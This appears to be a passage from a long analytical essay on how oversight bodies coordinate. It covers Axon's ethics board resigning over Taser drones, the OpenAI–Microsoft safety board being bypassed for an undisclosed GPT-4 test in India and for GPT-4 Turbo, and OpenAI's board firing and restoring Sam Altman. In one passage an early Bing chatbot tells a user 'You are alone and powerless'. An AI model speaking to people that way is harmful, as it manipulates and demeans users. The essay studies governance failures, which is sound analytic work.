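Four members voted in favor. Police in the United States were shooting and killing over a thousand people a year, and these members thought the safeguards were good enough for a trial in a few cities. The other eight doubted that police would follow the safeguards. Many agencies don't enforce their own policies, and officers almost never pay damages themselves. A successful pilot could also lead to sales across some 18,000 agencies that vary widely in quality. The research on ordinary Tasers was mixed. One study in Chicago suggested that giving officers Tasers raised their overall use of force by 10% without reducing their use of guns, although incidents fell after Axon changed its training materials.

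All the members called it a difficult decision. They also knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, and the nine later gave this as a reason they had been so firm about safeguards. The board had no veto, so it could not make the safeguards a condition of its approval. It could only hope that Axon would adopt them if the company rejected its advice not to go ahead.

### The announcement after Uvalde

On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced that it had formally begun developing Taser drones as part of a plan to stop mass shootings. The drones would be kept in schools and other public places, and remote operators would find the shooter using the building's cameras. The board had mentioned school shootings only briefly and had never evaluated this use. It had also warned Axon for years against real-time, persistent surveillance.

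Axon told the board about the Taser drone shortly before announcing it publicly, and members objected strongly. Barry Friedman, the law professor who chaired the board, recalled in The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* that he had "begged" Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, to consult the board first, as its operating principles required.

Smith was "catastrophically disappointed" that police in Uvalde had waited more than an hour to confront the gunman, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. He argued that the only workable response to a mass shooter was another person with a gun, and he wanted a public debate about an alternative. He also promised to listen to concerns over several years of development. His argument has some merit, since announcing the idea let far more people judge it than consulting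 only a board of about a dozen people bound by non-disclosure agreements. But Axon could have heard the board out before holding that debate. Friedman asked what the emergency was, and Axon didn't expect a working prototype until 2023 or a full system until 2024.

Dastin and Dave (2022) reported in *Axon halts Taser drone work* that Axon's shares rose nearly 6% when it announced the plan. Axon had been exploring the idea since at least 2016, and Smith had described such a system in a 2019 book, so the rise doesn't show that he announced the plan to raise the share price.

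### Why eight votes changed nothing

Eight of the board's twelve members voted against the pilot in May, one more than a majority required, so the vote wasn't a coordination failure. Opponents didn't hold back for fear of being alone, and the four who disagreed did so openly after a long discussion. The board lacked power, and management could ignore it, as Barrett (2022) pointed out in *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*. Axon had promised to consult the board before making such announcements, but members could only complain or leave if it broke that promise. None of the voting rules in the five-member model would have helped.

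Axon took the board's advice on facial recognition but not on the drone, possibly because the earlier advice was easier to follow. The board had concluded in 2019 that facial recognition wasn't reliable enough for police cameras, so Axon was giving up a product that wasn't ready. Its chief executive had promoted the drone for years. Two cases are too few to confirm this explanation, but a company's record of following easy advice is weak evidence of what it will do when the advice is hard to accept.

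### Nine resignations at once

After the announcement, several members publicly criticized the plan. One of them, law professor Danielle Citron, warned that resignations were likely, according to Al-Sibai's *Most of Company's Ethics Board Resigns in Disgust Over Taser-Wielding Drones*. On Sunday 5 June, another member, engineer Wael Abd-Almageed, told Reuters that he and eight colleagues were leaving. Axon announced the pause the same day. The nine published their reasons on Monday in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), writing that they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner".

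The pause came before the joint letter, but Smith probably already knew that the members were leaving. He attributed the pause to "feedback", and in the same statement he regretted that some members had withdrawn before Axon could address their technical questions.

Public criticism had been growing as well. Smith had taken questions on Reddit on the Friday, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had urged critics to take part. EFF cited the board's objections when it did so, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the resignations from that of the wider outcry. (It was also not a complete outsider, since one of the nine, Jennifer Lynch, worked there.)

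One resignation probably wouldn't have done as much. A member who resigns alone loses their seat and their early view of new products. The company can fill the seat, keep telling customers it has an ethics board, and perhaps blame the departure on a personal quarrel. Members therefore have reason to fear going first when resigning, just as they do when voting. When nine resign together, each still loses a seat, but nobody has to go first, and the company can't plausibly blame personal quarrels for all nine departures.

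A joint letter is a practical way for board members to act together. They can agree to sign only if enough others do, and they can quietly drop a draft that attracts too few names. Once the letter is published, signatories and readers all see the same names, so the extent of the disagreement becomes common knowledge. How the nine signatories reached agreement isn't public, but Abd-Almageed gave their number a day before the letter appeared, so they had evidently settled it among themselves by then.

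The resignations also gave outsiders a clear public signal they could cite without having followed a year of confidential meetings. The Jubitz Family Foundation, which promotes nonviolence, later submitted a shareholder proposal to end development of the drones. The foundation complained that Axon had announced the drones without seeking meaningful input from the board, and that the council that replaced the board also had no promise that Axon would heed its advice.

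The case is weaker evidence about fear than it looks, though. Members had spoken publicly before anyone resigned, so fear hadn't kept them quiet. Most of them also had careers at universities or advocacy groups, and leaving probably hurt them much less than it would hurt an employee. Acting together mainly made ignoring them more damaging for Axon.

More members resigned than had voted against the pilot. If the board had twelve members, at least one of the nine who resigned had voted for it. That person could have supported a narrow trial with strict safeguards and still objected to drones in schools, or to Axon's broken promise. But the Policing Project's press release, *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022), put the membership at thirteen, in which case one of the nine may not have voted.

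### Staying on, or threatening to leave

Three or four members stayed, depending on which count is right. One of them told the New York Times that he hoped to mitigate any harms, according to ADN America's *Arizona taser company Axon scraps plan to put one on a drone* (2022). That is a reasonable motive, because a member who stays can still argue for a supervisor's lock on the weapon after losing the argument about whether to build it. But if all eight opponents of the pilot were among the nine who resigned, every voter who stayed had supported it, and Axon would have heard mainly from people who already agreed with it. The remaining members had little time to reduce any harms, because the board disbanded soon afterwards.

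By resigning, the nine board members gave up most of their influence inside Axon. They also lost their view of what police suppliers were considering building, which they had called unparalleled in their statement. They could still speak publicly, and in January 2023 they published their reasoning and the safeguards they had designed, though their non-disclosure agreements limited them to discussing products that Axon had already made public.

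A threat to resign can preserve more than a resignation, because members who get what they asked for can stay and make the threat again over the next product, as long as the company still believes them. OpenAI's staff made such a threat in November 2023. Citron's warning came close to one, but by the time Axon paused the project, the nine members had decided to resign. An ultimatum on the day of the announcement might have won the same pause and kept the board in place. It might also have been pointless, since by then the members no longer trusted Axon to consult them.

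### Drones and outside advice since 2022

Axon remained interested in armed drones after the pause. Friedman and colleagues noted that by January 2023 Smith was trying to win over teachers, policymakers and the public. That July Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots, some of which could distract people with a noise as loud as a semiautomatic rifle. In September an Axon spokesperson told The Markup that the company was still exploring Taser drones but had none for sale.

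Axon also made its case to shareholders, estimating that police could likely have used an armed drone instead of lethal force in 57% of fatal police shootings. If that is roughly right, stopping the pilot may have been a false halt that led to avoidable deaths. But Axon gave The Markup no details of the analysis when asked, and even where police could have used a drone, it might not have worked.

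The Sky-Hero products that DRONELIFE (2025) described were for scouting. They included an indoor drone and a silent pole camera that SWAT teams can use to look into a building before they enter. In November 2026 Axon announced a much larger deal, a $1.2 billion investment in the American drone maker Skydio. Axon will become Skydio's exclusive distributor to public safety agencies in the United States and Canada, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights* (2026). Axon's progress on an armed drone is unclear, but a decision to sell one would matter more now than in 2022 because Axon will supply many more police drones.

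Axon's outside advice has become narrower. In September 2022 it created an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders. Axon calls the council independent, although an Axon executive vice president led it. Because the council reviews only a limited number of early-stage products each year, according to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*, members can't object to the products they never see, however well they coordinate.

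Facial recognition has come back too. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing it on Axon body cameras with a watch list of about 7,000 people, as Sentinel Colorado reported. Smith called the trial early-stage field research and argued that the technology had become much more accurate since 2019. That may be true, and the old board had objected partly because the technology was unreliable. After the trial had begun, Friedman told a reporter that Axon should publish its evaluations and that there had been too little public debate. If he had still chaired the board, he could have pressed Smith on this before the trial, though Smith might have overruled him again.

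## The joint OpenAI and Microsoft safety board, 2022 to 2023

The Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI and Microsoft set up in 2021 was supposed to clear powerful language models, developed by OpenAI and sold by both companies, before release, whereas Axon's board could only advise. In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on people in India before the board had cleared it. In 2023, according to OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, chief executive Sam Altman wrongly told her that a later version of GPT-4 could skip the board. Neither episode involved a failed vote, because Microsoft began its test without one and there would have been none on the later version if Murati had taken Altman's word.

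### What the board reviewed

The two companies had worked together since 2019. OpenAI developed its models on Microsoft's supercomputers, and Microsoft built them into its own products, so a model could reach the public through either company. Microsoft (2023) described the joint board in a policy update for the British government's AI Safety Summit. The companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or its use in another product. For each review, staff documented the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. By October 2023 several models, including GPT-4, had gone through this process.

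Microsoft then reviewed the finished product separately. This makes sense, because a product can have safeguards that the model alone lacks, such as content filters or a cap on conversation length. But a company that trusts its own second review may come to see the joint one as a formality.

### The test in India

Most of what is public about the India test comes from an investigation that Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published in The New Yorker in April 2026, based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarized their findings. Microsoft ran GPT-4 in its search engine, Bing, in India without users knowing. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without the joint board's clearance.

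Altman didn't tell OpenAI's own directors about it, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an inside account of his brief dismissal in November 2023. One director, Tasha McCauley, found out informally. Another, Helen Toner, later learned that the joint board had approved only one of several new GPT-4 features. McCauley testified at trial in 2026 that OpenAI's nonprofit structure worked only if its leaders kept the directors informed, and that the directors "had real doubts" about what Altman told them, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra.

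Outsiders took even longer to find out. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published a letter about the confidentiality agreements that kept them from voicing concerns. One of the organizers, Daniel Kokotajlo, told the New York Times that some staff believed Microsoft had put a new GPT-4 version into Bing before testing it properly. Microsoft denied this, and OpenAI said only that it was proud of its safety record. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) noted that this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint and found the letter thin, but allowed that the agreements might explain why. Microsoft later confirmed the episode, according to Madhyamam.

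The test was probably not very dangerous. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI and testified for Elon Musk's side at the trial, said that the India model posed no great risk. She was concerned about the precedent, because companies need to be following their safety procedures reliably by the time models become more dangerous. The board later reviewed GPT-4, and hundreds of millions of people have since used it or its successors.

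There is also an argument for testing early on real users. In February 2023, after Bing's new chatbot had unsettled a New York Times journalist, Microsoft's technology chief Kevin Scott said that such problems "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Microsoft counts gradual release among its safety measures, and a quiet trial in one country is a very gradual release. But the trial helps only if the company acts on the results. Fortune (2023) reported that months before the journalist's conversation, an earlier version of the chatbot had told a user in India named Gupta, "You are alone and powerless." It is unclear whether this version was running GPT-4. Semafor pointed out that Microsoft didn't at first reveal that it had tested the chatbot in India, or what it had learned there.

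### How one partner can release alone

OpenAI reportedly advised against the India test, but Microsoft could go ahead without its agreement. So people don't seem to have kept quiet for lack of allies. Something similar happened a few months later with the public launch of the Bing chatbot. OpenAI warned Microsoft that it was too early, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service*, but Microsoft launched anyway. After users found that long conversations went wrong, Microsoft limited them to five messages per chat and 50 a day. In Microsoft's favor, this was a quick repair, and a chatbot's mistakes are often easy to undo.

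On paper, a joint board that must clear every release gives each company a veto. If either company can put the model into a product without the board, the less worried one decides, as in the unilateralist's curse. This makes a big difference to which models get out. Suppose each company spots 70% of dangerous models and wrongly objects to 10% of safe ones, as the members did in the five-member example, and that their mistakes are independent:

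| Who can release a model | Dangerous models released | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies must agree | 9% | 19% |
| Either company can release alone | 51% | 1% |

The two companies probably relied on many of the same tests, which would narrow the gap. If the companies always made the same mistakes, both arrangements would release 30% of dangerous models. But partners also differ in how much they want to launch. Microsoft hoped to win search users from Google, and a company with that much to gain from a release will tend to be less worried than its partner.

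A joint board can therefore enforce a veto only to the extent that it controls the model. OpenAI could have kept GPT-4 out of Microsoft's products until the board had cleared it, if its contracts allowed that. Once Microsoft had a working version inside Bing, OpenAI could complain, but Microsoft was supplying its computing power and was about to invest $10 billion in it. An OpenAI executive might well have hesitated to quarrel publicly with Microsoft. This would be first-mover fear between companies, but there is no direct evidence that anyone at OpenAI held back for this reason.

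### GPT-4 Turbo

The second dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. In a video deposition played in court on 6 May 2026, Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the joint board. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether she believed he was telling the truth. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, whose account didn't match Altman's, and she made sure the model went to the board.

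So on Murati's account the review took place. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further, alleging that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review after falsely telling others that it didn't need one. The two versions conflict, and Murati was much closer to the events. Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofits, about his version. Schizer said a board couldn't accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming that Molo would prove the facts, so his answer is an opinion about governance and isn't evidence of what Altman did.

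A memo by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, repeats Murati's story but doesn't independently confirm it. Sutskever sent the 52-page memo to OpenAI's independent directors in 2023. It accused Altman of a pattern of lying, and one section accused him of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion of the safety board. In his deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said that all the screenshots in that section had come from Murati and that he had never spoken to Kwon about it. He didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said of Altman's position, though he had thought at the time that he did. He had learned nothing since that contradicted Murati's story, but Kwon would be a better second witness than Sutskever.

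Murati's evidence deserves some weight because she was under oath and describing a conversation she took part in. She now runs a rival AI company, which gives her a possible motive to damage Altman, but she also testified that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive in 2023, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She can't establish what Altman was thinking, though. Kwon's answer shows that Altman's statement was wrong, but not that he lied. Altman may have misunderstood something Kwon said, or assumed that a variant of a model the board had already reviewed didn't need a second review.

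Altman testified the following week. When Musk's lawyers attacked his credibility, citing Murati and others, he replied, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. His reply answered the general charge but did not explain the conversation about GPT-4 Turbo.

The verdict in Musk's lawsuit didn't explain it either. Musk had sued over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, and before the jurors came in, the judge told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to AP's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk* (2026). On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). The jurors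 never reached the separate question of whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its charitable duties, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. OpenAI and Microsoft won because Musk missed a deadline, so the result isn't evidence for or against their conduct over the safety board.

### A skipped review compared with a lost vote

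Axon overrode its ethics board's vote against the Taser drone, but because the board had voted, the opponents knew who their allies were and how many they had, and the members who later resigned could cite a recorded result. If someone instead decides that a model doesn't need a review, the board's members may not know there was anything to decide. They can't count their allies, and they have no result to cite if the release goes badly. The five voting rules in the earlier model would all perform equally badly here, because each assumes that a vote takes place.

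This gives a lot of power to whoever decides which models need a review. If a model is ready and only the board is holding it back, the decision to exempt it is also the decision to release it. Reviewing every small update would waste the board's time, and the capability thresholds that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on were a sensible way to avoid that, but someone still had to apply them. With GPT-4 Turbo, that meant judging whether a cheaper and faster version of a reviewed model was different enough to need its own review, and reasonable people could have disagreed. It would be odd to leave that judgment to the legal team, and worse to leave it to a chief executive who wants to launch.

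One fix would be to send every proposed exemption to all board members in writing and let any one of them require a review of the model. Members acting alone would make more mistakes, but each mistake would lead only to an unnecessary review, which is much less harmful than a false halt. Each member might leave the checking to the others, as in the volunteer's dilemma, so it would help to make one person responsible for it. OpenAI's releases now go to its own Safety and Security Committee, where the same question arises about which models the committee gets to see.

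Murati's check worked without any such rule. She only had to ask Kwon, and she was senior enough to send the model to the board afterwards. A junior engineer who heard the same thing from the chief executive might not have asked. Murati also complained that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", which is easiest to do in private conversations when people don't tell each other what they heard. If he had claimed the exemption in a message to the whole board and the legal team, Kwon would have read the claim about his own team's advice and could have corrected it.

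## The OpenAI board's dismissal and return of Sam Altman, November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board of directors fired Sam Altman, and four days later the company announced his return. The directors didn't stop or delay any AI system. An independent review by the law firm WilmerHale attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI mess resolved* (2024). The case matters here because the directors had full legal power, and sworn testimony describes how they came to act together and later became divided.

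The directors' concerns about trust and safety were hard to separate. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, published deposition extracts in which McCauley confirmed six issues behind the firing. Three concerned what Altman had said, or failed to say, about reviews by the joint safety board with Microsoft. The others were ChatGPT's launch without telling the directors beforehand, Altman's slowness in adding a safety expert to the board, and his claim that McCauley wanted Toner off it. The directors doubted what Altman told them about safety, but this does not mean they believed a particular model was dangerous. After stepping down, Toner wrote that the directors had not wanted to slow OpenAI's work.

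### A year of waiting for a majority

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. In his deposition he rejected the word "planning", because for most of that time removal hadn't seemed feasible. He was waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which eventually happened after several directors left. The six remaining directors were Altman, Sutskever, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and three independent directors: Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora.

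Removing Altman required four of the board's six votes. Altman and Brockman were certain to oppose it, so Sutskever and the three independents had to be unanimous. By the formula in the five-member model, each of those four should vote for removal only if a successful removal is worth more than three times the loss from a failed one. But that model assumes that members don't talk before they vote.

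The directors had reason to think they could lose their seats if they tried to remove Altman and failed. In April 2023 Altman had emailed the board to suggest that D'Angelo step down over a conflict of interest. Toner testified that D'Angelo clearly didn't meet the criteria the board had discussed, and that Altman and Brockman seemed to be looking for an excuse to remove him because he had become a more active director. In October Toner published an article that criticized OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised its rival Anthropic. Sutskever and Altman discussed whether she should leave the board, and at one point Sutskever supported the idea. Within weeks he and Toner both voted to remove Altman.

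Toner testified that the firing began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about Altman. The independent directors already had some concerns of their own. D'Angelo, for example, had been at a dinner where he heard questions about OpenAI's startup fund, and when he followed up, the board learned that Altman owned it. After several conversations, the three independent directors asked Sutskever for screenshots. He wrote the 52-page memo and sent it only to them, in a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear".

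This secrecy made the directors less afraid to be the first to object. A director who confided a doubt and found no support would lose little as long as Altman never heard about it. Each of the four could also learn what the others thought before opposing Altman openly, and Altman had no chance to win them back one at a time. On 16 November, all four signed the document that dismissed him (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*).

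Up to that point, the directors had solved their coordination problem. Sutskever had long wanted Altman removed, held back while he lacked the votes, and acted when he could get them. This fits the second of the three tests well, although he talked more about counting votes than about being afraid.

### Unchecked evidence and no allies

Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, OpenAI's technology chief. Sutskever heard one allegation, about why Altman had left the startup accelerator Y Combinator, from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He said he had fully believed Murati and hadn't thought to check with the people named in the memo. The memo suggested people the board might want to interview, but he didn't recall the directors discussing whether to do so. By the time of his deposition, he had learned "the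 critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

The four directors' signatures were weaker evidence than they seemed, because if Murati's account was one-sided, it could have misled all of them. But they also knew some things directly. Toner had found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, and the whole board had received the email about D'Angelo.

Checking the evidence would have risked secrecy, because any executive the directors interviewed might have told Altman. Outside lawyers could perhaps have compared the memo with company documents more quietly. Sutskever thought the process was rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, according to the summary OpenAI published.

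The directors hadn't recruited allies outside the board, either. The night before they dismissed Altman, they told Murati that she would be interim chief executive. She warned Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard he was being dismissed, according to GeekWire's review of more than 200 court documents. Sutskever had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way". Bret Taylor, who later chaired the board, said the review found that the old directors acted in good faith but did not foresee some of the instability that followed, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

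### From the announcement to the surrender

The board told Altman at noon on Friday that he was dismissed, and posted its statement immediately. It said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. According to Lopatto (2026), Altman testified that he had warned the directors a blog post would cause chaos, and that they had replied it was too late to stop it. He had an obvious interest in stopping them, but he was right about the chaos, and by that night Brockman, the research head Jakub Pachocki and several other researchers had resigned.

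McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup", according to Piedmont Exedra. That account was simpler than the board's explanation for Altman's removal, which had been one vague sentence. On Sunday the board issued another statement, which cited his "lack of transparency" and again gave no example.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he never got a specific explanation for the firing either. He called the board's handling of it "amateur city", according to GeekWire's *‘Strong, strong no’*. By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could take in OpenAI's staff, and on Sunday night Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman and key colleagues. He later said that he would have preferred a different outcome, but that losing them to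 competitors would have been worse.

Other investors pressed for Altman's return, and one, Vinod Khosla, publicly blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'", a philanthropic movement to which Toner had ties. According to Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, Toner said an OpenAI lawyer warned her that she would breach her fiduciary duties if she didn't resign at once and the company then collapsed. She called this an intimidation tactic.

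Murati's support might have helped the directors most, since they had just put her in charge and her complaints had helped persuade them to dismiss Altman. But she was soon working for his return. Between Sunday evening and Monday morning, she and Altman exchanged 78 text messages. When he asked whether things were going well, she answered that they were "directionally very bad", and she hoped Nadella could "help undo this". That night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch.

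Toner thought that Murati was waiting to see who would win and "didn't realize that she was the wind". By Toner's account, Murati wanted the board to establish the decision's legitimacy before she would serve as interim chief, and didn't see that her own support could do much to establish it. Murati also seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had influenced the directors. If Toner is right, Murati held back because she was waiting for others to support the decision, and anyone who was waiting for her support held back for the same reason.

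Murati says she never wanted Altman gone. She testified that her concerns were "completely management related" and that the board hadn't followed a process people could trust. She had also pressed the directors for a fuller explanation, according to The Law Reporters' *Former Tech Chief Accuses Altman of Sowing ‘Chaos’, Distrust Among Executives*. In 2022 she had written a list of complaints about Altman's management and apparently shared it with him, so she was willing to criticize him directly, but that is much less risky than publicly backing his dismissal. A text she sent Altman on Sunday night also complicates her story, because in it she said the directors had walked her through "all the reasons". Murati may have disagreed with the directors all along, or she may have changed sides when they started losing, and her messages are compatible with both.

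Sutskever gave in on Monday and signed a staff letter demanding that every director resign, himself included. He had avoided the internet for most of the weekend and didn't know at first about Microsoft's plan, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Early on Monday morning, Murati texted Kevin Scott that they were close to getting the board to resign and that Sutskever had signed.

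Altman and Brockman were off the board, so the three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, could still have outvoted Sutskever after his reversal. They gave up because most of the company had threatened to leave. On Tuesday they accepted Altman's return and a new board made up of Taylor, the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors who had remained after Altman's dismissal to keep his seat.

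Microsoft had no seat on the old board, but Altman asked Microsoft executives about candidates for the new one. Nadella acknowledged objecting to two people, including Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, because of their ties to competitors. He also testified that OpenAI's board could have ignored him. The new board gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat.

### A letter with a visible count

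The letter's signatories accused the directors of being incapable of overseeing OpenAI. They said they might leave for Microsoft's new subsidiary, and would do so "imminently" unless all the directors resigned and Altman and Brockman came back. They also wrote that Microsoft had promised positions for everyone, according to *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*.

Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reported nearly 500 signatures, about 65% of the staff. Later on Monday, the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported more than 700 out of roughly 770 staff, or over 90%. The total eventually reached 738 according to Gizmodo's *Former OpenAI Exec Explains Why He Tried to Do a Coup*, while Field puts it above 750.

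An employee deciding whether to sign faced a version of the stag hunt. Suppose Altman's return is worth 3 to the employee, and a failed revolt would cost 6 in lost pay and shares. Signing is worthwhile only if the employee thinks the revolt has more than a two in three chance of succeeding. If a guaranteed job at Microsoft cuts the loss to 1, a chance above one in four is enough. Each signature on the letter raised the perceived chance of success for the next person.

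The threat was also conditional, so nobody had to resign first. Unlike Axon's nine board members, OpenAI's staff got what they wanted without leaving.

Once most of the company had signed the letter, the few who hadn't stood out, so they probably also felt social pressure to sign. Employees were posting hearts in support of Altman, and after the letter became public, many posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people", as The Guardian reported. The last 200 signatures are therefore weaker evidence of what people thought than the first 200.

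The number of signatures could be a misleading measure of support for Altman. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher who later testified for Musk's side, told the jury that she signed because she feared OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. It is unknown how many others signed for similar reasons.

The campaign wasn't entirely independent of Altman, either. He texted Murati to ask whether it was time to send the letter. She replied that it "wouldn't matter" because the directors didn't care if everyone quit, but she was still the first to sign it.

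The directors lacked a comparable focal signal, because their case was what Toner called "a pattern of behavior", with no single cause for dismissal. A pattern takes a long time to explain, and people can reasonably disagree about when it becomes serious enough to dismiss someone. An employee who suspected that the board had a point couldn't tell how many colleagues agreed, and had no list to sign in the board's favor.

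Some of McCauley's six issues were specific enough for the board to publish. For example, it could have announced that Altman had misreported legal advice about a safety review, if it had first confirmed this with Jason Kwon, the lawyer concerned. Sympathetic employees would then have had a fact to cite, and would have known that their colleagues had seen it too. It's unclear why the directors didn't do this. They may have wanted to protect Murati as a source, or feared a lawsuit. The announcement might not have worked anyway, since many employees could have believed it and still thought it a poor reason to fire Altman.

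### Money, jobs, loyalty and fear for the company

Microsoft estimated that matching the pay and unvested equity of OpenAI's staff would cost about $25 billion, or over $30 million per employee on average, though the shares were surely spread unevenly. Equity is therefore a plausible motive for staff to have wanted the company to survive, but the evidence is circumstantial. The staff's letter mentioned the directors' competence, their handling of the firing, and the Microsoft jobs.

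The job offer made the threat to leave much more believable, but it didn't start the revolt. On Sunday morning, hours before Nadella's public announcement, Scott emailed colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to express loyalty and say they would resign. So loyalty, or at least anger at the board, motivated many employees before the job offer did.

Fear for the company has the best support in sworn testimony. Murati said OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). Campbell thought Altman's return was the best way to keep it from disintegrating. This fear was partly self-fulfilling, because the main danger to the company was that its staff would leave. If everyone had expected their colleagues to stay, people with no strong feelings about Altman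 would have had little reason to sign.

Sutskever gave the same reason for his own reversal, saying he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed". In his deposition he denied having worried about his equity that weekend. He wouldn't say what it was worth, on his lawyer's instructions, but a text from Lightcap implied he had about $4 billion in vested shares. At the trial in May 2026 he put his stake at roughly $7 billion.

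His denial is hard to test, because saving the company also protected the value of his shares. He held that stake when he voted to fire Altman, which suggests that money wasn't his main concern. But he had expected staff to react calmly, so he may not have thought he was risking much. When he gave the deposition, he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and believed the company was probably paying his legal fees. The record supports fear for the company more strongly than a financial motive, but it doesn't rule out that he had both.

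The independent directors were those with no financial interest in OpenAI, so equity doesn't explain why they gave in. The lawyer's warning gave Toner a personal reason to resign, but she didn't do so at once.

They also disagreed with Sutskever about whether OpenAI had to be preserved. When executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but that at the time his answer was "definitely 'No'". That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was very unhappy with the idea and remembered the others as much more supportive. The talks soon ended because of practical obstacles.

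After that, a promise to stand together would probably not have kept the four directors united. They had agreed to remove Altman, but they had not agreed on how much damage to accept to keep him out. Even if Sutskever was sure of his colleagues' votes, he could still prefer to let Altman return.

### Failed coordination or a rash decision

On one reading, the directors failed to coordinate with enough people. They assembled the four votes that the law required, but a dismissal also needed senior staff and Microsoft to accept it, and the directors approached neither in time. McCauley testified that OpenAI's senior leaders had expressed concerns about Altman. If Murati and a few others had confirmed those concerns publicly on Friday, fewer employees might have signed the letter, and Nadella might have been more cautious about backing Altman.

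The weak point in this reading is its assumption that people privately agreed Altman should go. There is good evidence that the directors wanted him gone and that some executives had complaints about him, but little that the executives wanted him fired and none that most of the staff did. Murati's testimony that she wanted him to stay counts against the assumption, even though her behavior before the firing had encouraged the directors.

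On the other reading, the board acted rashly, and the staff were right to force a reversal. The directors relied on secondhand evidence, didn't hear Altman's side and gave the public almost no reason. WilmerHale found that they had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The reversal can also be defended on safety grounds, because if the staff had gone to Microsoft, the nonprofit's directors would have had very little left to oversee, and the same people would have carried on similar work outside the directors' control.

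The review supports this reading more strongly on process than on whether Altman deserved to be dismissed. OpenAI published only a summary, and Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the investigation, had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. McCauley testified that she had doubted Taylor could be impartial about Altman, but Sutskever said he knew of no reason to question either man's independence.

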